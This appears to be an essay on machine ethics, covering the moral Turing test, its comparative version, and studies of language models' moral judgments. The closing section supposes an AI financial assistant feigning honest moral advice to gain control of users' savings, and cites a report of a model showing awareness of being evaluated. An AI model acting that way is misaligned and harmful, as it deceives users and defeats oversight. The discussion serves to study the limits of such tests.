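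The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defended learning from cases in an exchange with Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*. He argued that no general criteria determine whether someone has been negligent, yet people who understand the concept can tell in each case. He concluded that trying to build machines that follow moral principles was a mistake. Neural networks might instead learn from examples under guidance, as children do. Engineers might then copy the skill between machines, which is impossible with children. Allen agreed with much of this but wanted to keep principles as rules of thumb. If something mattered in one case, that is a reason to check whether it matters in the next.

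Training does not require anyone to state a complete moral theory, but someone still has to decide which answers to reward. Two teachers who disagree about lying to patients will train robots that behave differently. A trained network may also be unable to explain its decision by citing a rule. Allen counts the ability to do so as an advantage of machines with explicit principles.

Evolution might seem to remove the need for a teacher. Researchers usually study the evolution of cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. These are typical payoffs, with the first player's score given first:

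| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Cooperating can score more when the game is repeated. "Tit for tat" is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, two players who use it score 30 each. A player who always defects scores 14 against tit for tat, which scores 9, and two constant defectors score 10 each.

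Now suppose that players meet at random and that strategies with higher scores leave more copies of themselves. If a share p of the population plays tit for tat and everyone else always defects, tit for tat scores higher on average when:

30p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p), so p > 1/17.

When more than about 5.9% of the players use tit for tat, the strategy spreads until it takes over, even though no player has any concept of fairness.

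In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson ran tournaments of such games between simple programs. In his version, programs could also examine one another's principles before moving, and some that followed moral constraints did better than amoral rivals. This supports the idea that something like morality can emerge without anyone programming a moral theory.

However, a successful strategy need not be a moral one. A program could defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does not retaliate. Against a partner that always cooperates, it would score 50 in ten rounds and leave the partner with nothing, while tit for tat would score only 30. One of Danielson's most successful programs similarly took advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally. The payoffs also leave out everyone who is not playing. Two firms that keep a secret agreement to charge high prices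 are cooperating in the game's sense, at their customers' expense.

A designer could change the payoffs to penalise such behaviour, but would first need to know what counts as moral. In a second article, Wallach (2007) asks how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral", and suspects that greed may be essential to evolution.

### Human faults or impossible perfection

Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded that designers face a dilemma. If they build a machine that behaves like a human, it will sometimes do wrong, and people may not accept that from a machine. But one that never does wrong may need calculations that no computer can finish.

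One reply is that humans cannot finish those calculations either. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people tend to take the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing them all. Wallach extends this idea to ethics as "bounded morality", in which people rely on rules of thumb and feelings, yet they still regard one another as capable of acting morally. Many utilitarians also treat their principle as a standard for judging acts, not a procedure to run before each one. Allen came close to this view in 2011, when he suggested that ethical theories may be mainly useful for evaluating actions afterwards. A robot could then act quickly on trained habits, and its designers could use the theories to find and correct the habits that led to harm.

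This reply is convincing against the claim that an AMA must be perfect, because an imperfect machine could still do wrong less often than people do. But it does not show that every approximation is good enough. The robot that looked only a week ahead was approximating too, and it kept the woman from making a friend. Copying makes such errors more serious, because a million robots with the same program will all make the same mistake in the same situation, though a single update could correct them all. Whether an approximation is acceptable depends on how often and how badly it goes wrong, compared with the people who would otherwise decide. The proposed moral Turing test was one way to make that comparison.

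### From the top down and from the bottom up

In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach named the two kinds of approach "top-down" and "bottom-up", terms that researchers still use. In a top-down design, a general theory such as utilitarianism, or a set of rules such as Asimov's Laws, governs how the machine evaluates its options. In a bottom-up design, the machine acquires its standards through learning or evolution. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) relate this contrast to a choice between teaching machines ethics and teaching them what people happen to prefer. Allen expected that a capable AMA would need both approaches, with explicit principles to check and adjust its quick learned reactions.

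Today's language models are hybrids of roughly this kind. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, which includes much argument about right and wrong. Developers then train them on ratings of their answers, often guided by written principles. In the robot constitution experiments by Sermanet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched most of the human judgments even when it had no constitution.

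Most of the model's computing took place during training. To reach a decision, it did not have to compare ten billion sequences of acts or simulate a world in which everyone followed its maxim. The computing needed for each decision is therefore a much weaker objection than it seemed in 2000. The other half of the dilemma remains. That test measured agreement with human judges, so a model could score 100% and still make every mistake the judges made.

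## The moral Turing test and its comparative version

Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted to judge an artificial moral agent without first settling which moral theory is correct. They adapted the test that Alan Turing proposed for machine intelligence in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine tries to make the interrogator mistake it for the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

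The moral Turing test is attractive for ethics because it uses human performance as the standard, so judges can compare a machine with a human without sharing a moral theory. A follower of Mill and a follower of Kant may disagree about why a carer should not lie to a patient, but both can usually recognise a sensible, well-considered answer.

### From conversation to conduct

The first version, the moral Turing test (MTT), is Turing's game with the conversation restricted to morality. An interrogator might ask whether a carer may lie to get a patient to take her medicine, and then change the details to see whether the answer changes sensibly. The machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more accurately than chance.

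A conversation mainly tests whether an agent can give reasons, which suits Kant's ethics better than Mill's. A fluent hypocrite might do better than a kind person who struggles to explain herself. The household robot that calls an ambulance whenever the person in its care falls would fail the test if it could not talk.

Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore considered a second version based on conduct. Judges read pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, after an editor has removed everything that would reveal which is which. The machine fails if the judges identify it more often than chance. The editing would be difficult in practice. A report that a carer heard no answer from the bathroom, knocked twice and went in could describe either a human or a machine, but knocking at intervals of exactly thirty seconds would suggest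 a machine.

Another problem with both versions is that judges might recognise the machine because it behaves better than people do. If a carer answered the tenth call of the night as patiently as the first, judges would probably conclude that it was not human, so a robot might have to lose its temper occasionally to pass.

The comparative moral Turing test (cMTT) removes that defect by asking judges whether one agent is less moral than the other, based on the same kind of paired descriptions. The machine passes if judges do not pick it as the less moral agent more often than they pick the human, even if they can tell which agent is the machine.

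### A hundred comparisons

Suppose judges read 100 pairs of actions and correctly identify the machine in 80. Judges who guessed would get about 50 right, and would get at least 59 less than 5% of the time, so the machine clearly fails the original test. The same judges call the machine the less moral agent in 40 pairs and the human in the other 60, so the machine comfortably passes the comparative test.

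Suppose that in three of those 40 pairs the machine's action caused a death, while the human's 60 failings were all sharp words and broken promises. The count is still 40 to 60, so the machine still passes. Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves recognized that a machine with a good overall record can still do a few things that nobody would tolerate.

An obvious fix is to weight each failing by its severity. If a death counts 100 and every other failing counts 1, the machine's total is 3 × 100 + 37 = 337 against the human's 60, and the machine fails. But somebody has to decide how many broken promises are as bad as a death, or whether any number could be. Moral theories disagree about such questions, so weighting brings back the dispute the test was supposed to avoid. A cruder rule, which fails any machine that causes an avoidable death, needs less agreement and would probably work for a household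 robot. It would not work for driverless cars, because a large enough fleet will eventually make a fatal mistake even if it kills far fewer people than human drivers do.

The authors also worried that the test sets a merely human standard. People often behave badly, and a machine may pass by behaving no worse than a careless person. The result therefore depends on which human the tester chooses. The choice is easy if, for example, a hospital is considering a robot for the night shift, because the relevant comparison is the person who would otherwise work it. The choice is much harder when the machine will advise millions of people who would otherwise have asked a friend, a priest or nobody.

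### Language models as moral judges

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran the first prominent trial with a language model, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as holding a man at gunpoint for money, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with the first answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. They limited GPT-4's answers to 600 characters because they would otherwise have been much longer.

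A broadly representative group of 299 US adults completed the survey, and 286 passed the attention checks. They first compared the answers without knowing that a computer had written some of them. For each of ten qualities, they picked one answer or said they had no preference. They favoured GPT-4 on seven, including virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and intelligence, and showed no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. The margins were modest on the more moral qualities. Over the ten pairs, GPT-4 led by an average of about three pairs for intelligence but only 1.2 for virtue.

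The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time on average, from 58% for a case of fire-setting to 82% for a case about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore failed the MTT and passed the cMTT, much like the machine in the invented example. The 71% is also close to the figure in Turing's prediction, although Turing imagined a machine that was trying to pass for human and an interrogator who could ask questions.

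Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers by the quality of their moral reasoning, but the data fit an explanation based on wording and length at least as well. When asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants cited word choice and 70% cited length, and GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the students'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes even the favourable ratings of GPT-4's answers to style.

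The trial was also much narrower than the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser had described. Its participants compared written opinions about what somebody else had done, such as armed robbery, which most people already know is wrong. GPT-4 did not have to notice a problem, choose an action or give anything up. The comparative test was meant to compare records of conduct, so an agent that explained well why carers should respect privacy would still lose if it walked in on its patient. Jindal and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a danger in writing and keeping to a safety limit.

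*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with a more demanding human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. However, some of Appiah's columns may have been in the model's training data.

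Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using 20 columns that appeared after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. Judges who did not know the source picked the model's advice as more useful in 57% of choices, with 59.6% among members of the public and 55.5% in a small panel of academics and clergy. With so few experts, 55.5% is too close to half to show a real preference. Because the model copied Appiah's style, the study provides better evidence about the content of the advice than the earlier trials do. But the more useful advice is not necessarily the more moral advice, since a reader who wants to skip a family funeral may find it useful to be told that they can.

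*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) compared language models with 30 ordinary people on questions that included some of the hardest dilemmas in moral psychology, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Judges earned a small bonus for each correct identification. They were right 64% of the time against one GPT-3.5 model, davinci-002, and 71% against its successor, davinci-003. They agreed more with the humans on questions with no moral stakes, and more with the models on personal dilemmas like the footbridge.

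The second preference was statistically clear only for davinci-003, and it may reflect that model's verdicts as much as its reasoning. Davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing someone in such cases less often than the human writers did, and the researchers measured agreement with the yes-or-no verdict and the justification together. A judge who thought pushing the man was deeply wrong would have favoured the model's answer for opposing it, even if the justification was clumsy.

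Garcia and colleagues also found that judges agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. Meincke and colleagues saw a related effect in a second experiment with 642 people. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert. Of those who saw both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who saw them without labels. A comparative test is therefore fair only if judges do not know or guess the source. Aharoni and colleagues largely succeeded in hiding it, since only seven of their participants suspected a non-human author. Hiding the source will become harder as more people learn to recognise a chatbot's prose.

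To hide the source of davinci-002's answers, Garcia and colleagues had them shortened and typing errors added. Judges then identified the model's answers less often, though still above chance. They also favored neither the model nor the human on personal dilemmas after the rewriting. This is only weak evidence that more polished writing had made judges agree with the model more, because davinci-002 had no clear advantage on those dilemmas before the rewriting, and neither length nor typing errors predicted agreement.

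### What the ratings leave out

Other researchers have tested moral reasoning without asking whether people like the result. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) found that language models generally did better than non-experts on the short, tidy scenarios that most studies use. But several models did significantly worse than people at picking out the important facts in new scenarios that hid them among irrelevant details. This bears directly on the comparative test, because anyone who writes a short description of an action has already decided which facts matter. A carer in a noisy house has to notice without that help that a particular silence is a bad sign.

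Agreement with human opinion is also easy to overstate. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a comparison of two OpenAI models, davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' predictions correlated highly with the average human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. This is possible because a model that rated every act one point more harshly than people did would correlate perfectly with their ratings without ever matching them. Such a gap might help a judge identify the machine in an MTT, but it would not show that the machine was less moral.

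In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that recent studies have been too pessimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' ordinary answers scored between 68% and 72% on these rubrics. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics themselves, as the philosophers had, the models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They argue that the original scores understated what the models could do, because an essay can leave out a consideration that its writer knows.

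That is a fair criticism of the scoring, but writing lists separates strong models from weak ones very poorly. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. Knowing what might matter seems easier than deciding what matters most in a particular case, which a carer has to do every time.

Zhu and Lazar's results also show a problem with using humans as the standard. The models' lists contained more than twice as many distinctive points as the philosophers' lists, in a sample chosen to favour the philosophers, though a longer list is not necessarily wiser. Of the philosophers' rubrics, 44% broke the benchmark's requirement of generality, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. When a machine disagrees with a human marking scheme, the marking scheme may therefore be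 wrong, and a test that treats human answers as correct cannot detect this.

The trials in which people compared answers used models released between 2022 and 2024, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. A current model would probably do at least as well in such a trial. It is harder to say how it would do in a comparison of conduct, which none of these trials attempted.

### Should a machine have to pass?

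Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that the test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system ethically. They propose verification instead, which requires designers to make the system's behaviour transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms on which it bases its decisions. An inspector could then look up the household robot's rule that privacy yields only to serious danger and work out when it would open a closed door, even in situations that the test's comparisons had not covered.

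Verification is clearly better for a robot with a limited job and rules that people can read, but it does not establish that the rules are good. A robot could provably follow the Three Laws and still take itself apart because a bully told it to, and people would have to look at what it did to see that something was wrong. Verification is also hard to apply to language models, because their training does not produce a list of norms for an inspector to read. Developers can write a constitution for a model, but they still have to test whether the model follows it. Arnold and Scheutz's objection therefore counts heavily against relying on the test alone and much less against using it alongside inspection.

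Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the MTT as a good "sufficiency test" for whether an AI acts morally. Passing is enough to show that the machine acts morally, but failing shows nothing. A machine that judges recognise by its unusual patience would therefore fail the MTT, but this would not show that it is immoral. Diane Proudfoot disputed the link to Turing in "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test" (2024), and Bohn published a reply in 2025. The dispute matters more for the MTT than for the cMTT, in which judges decide which agent behaved worse. That comparison does not depend on imitation, so the cMTT could be defended even if it had nothing to do with Turing.

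Robert Sparrow's *The Turing triage test* (2004) concerns a machine's moral standing, or whether people owe it anything, which neither the moral Turing test nor its comparative version settles. A machine passes Sparrow's test when choosing between saving it and saving a human would be as real a dilemma as choosing which of two humans to save.

Bohn's claim that a pass is sufficient is hardest to accept for a machine that answers well only to win trust. Suppose a financial assistant's real goal is to gain control of its users' savings. It would have good reason to give scrupulous moral advice until they handed over their passwords, and judges who read the advice could not distinguish it from an honest assistant's. Aharoni and colleagues make a milder version of this point, noting that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026),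 in "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card", quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

Records of conduct offer some protection if the machine could not know which of its actions judges would later read. A tester could pick actions at random from months of ordinary work instead of setting an examination. But a machine waiting for a large enough opportunity would have a spotless record until it acted. To catch it earlier, someone would have to examine how it reaches its decisions, as Arnold and Scheutz recommend.
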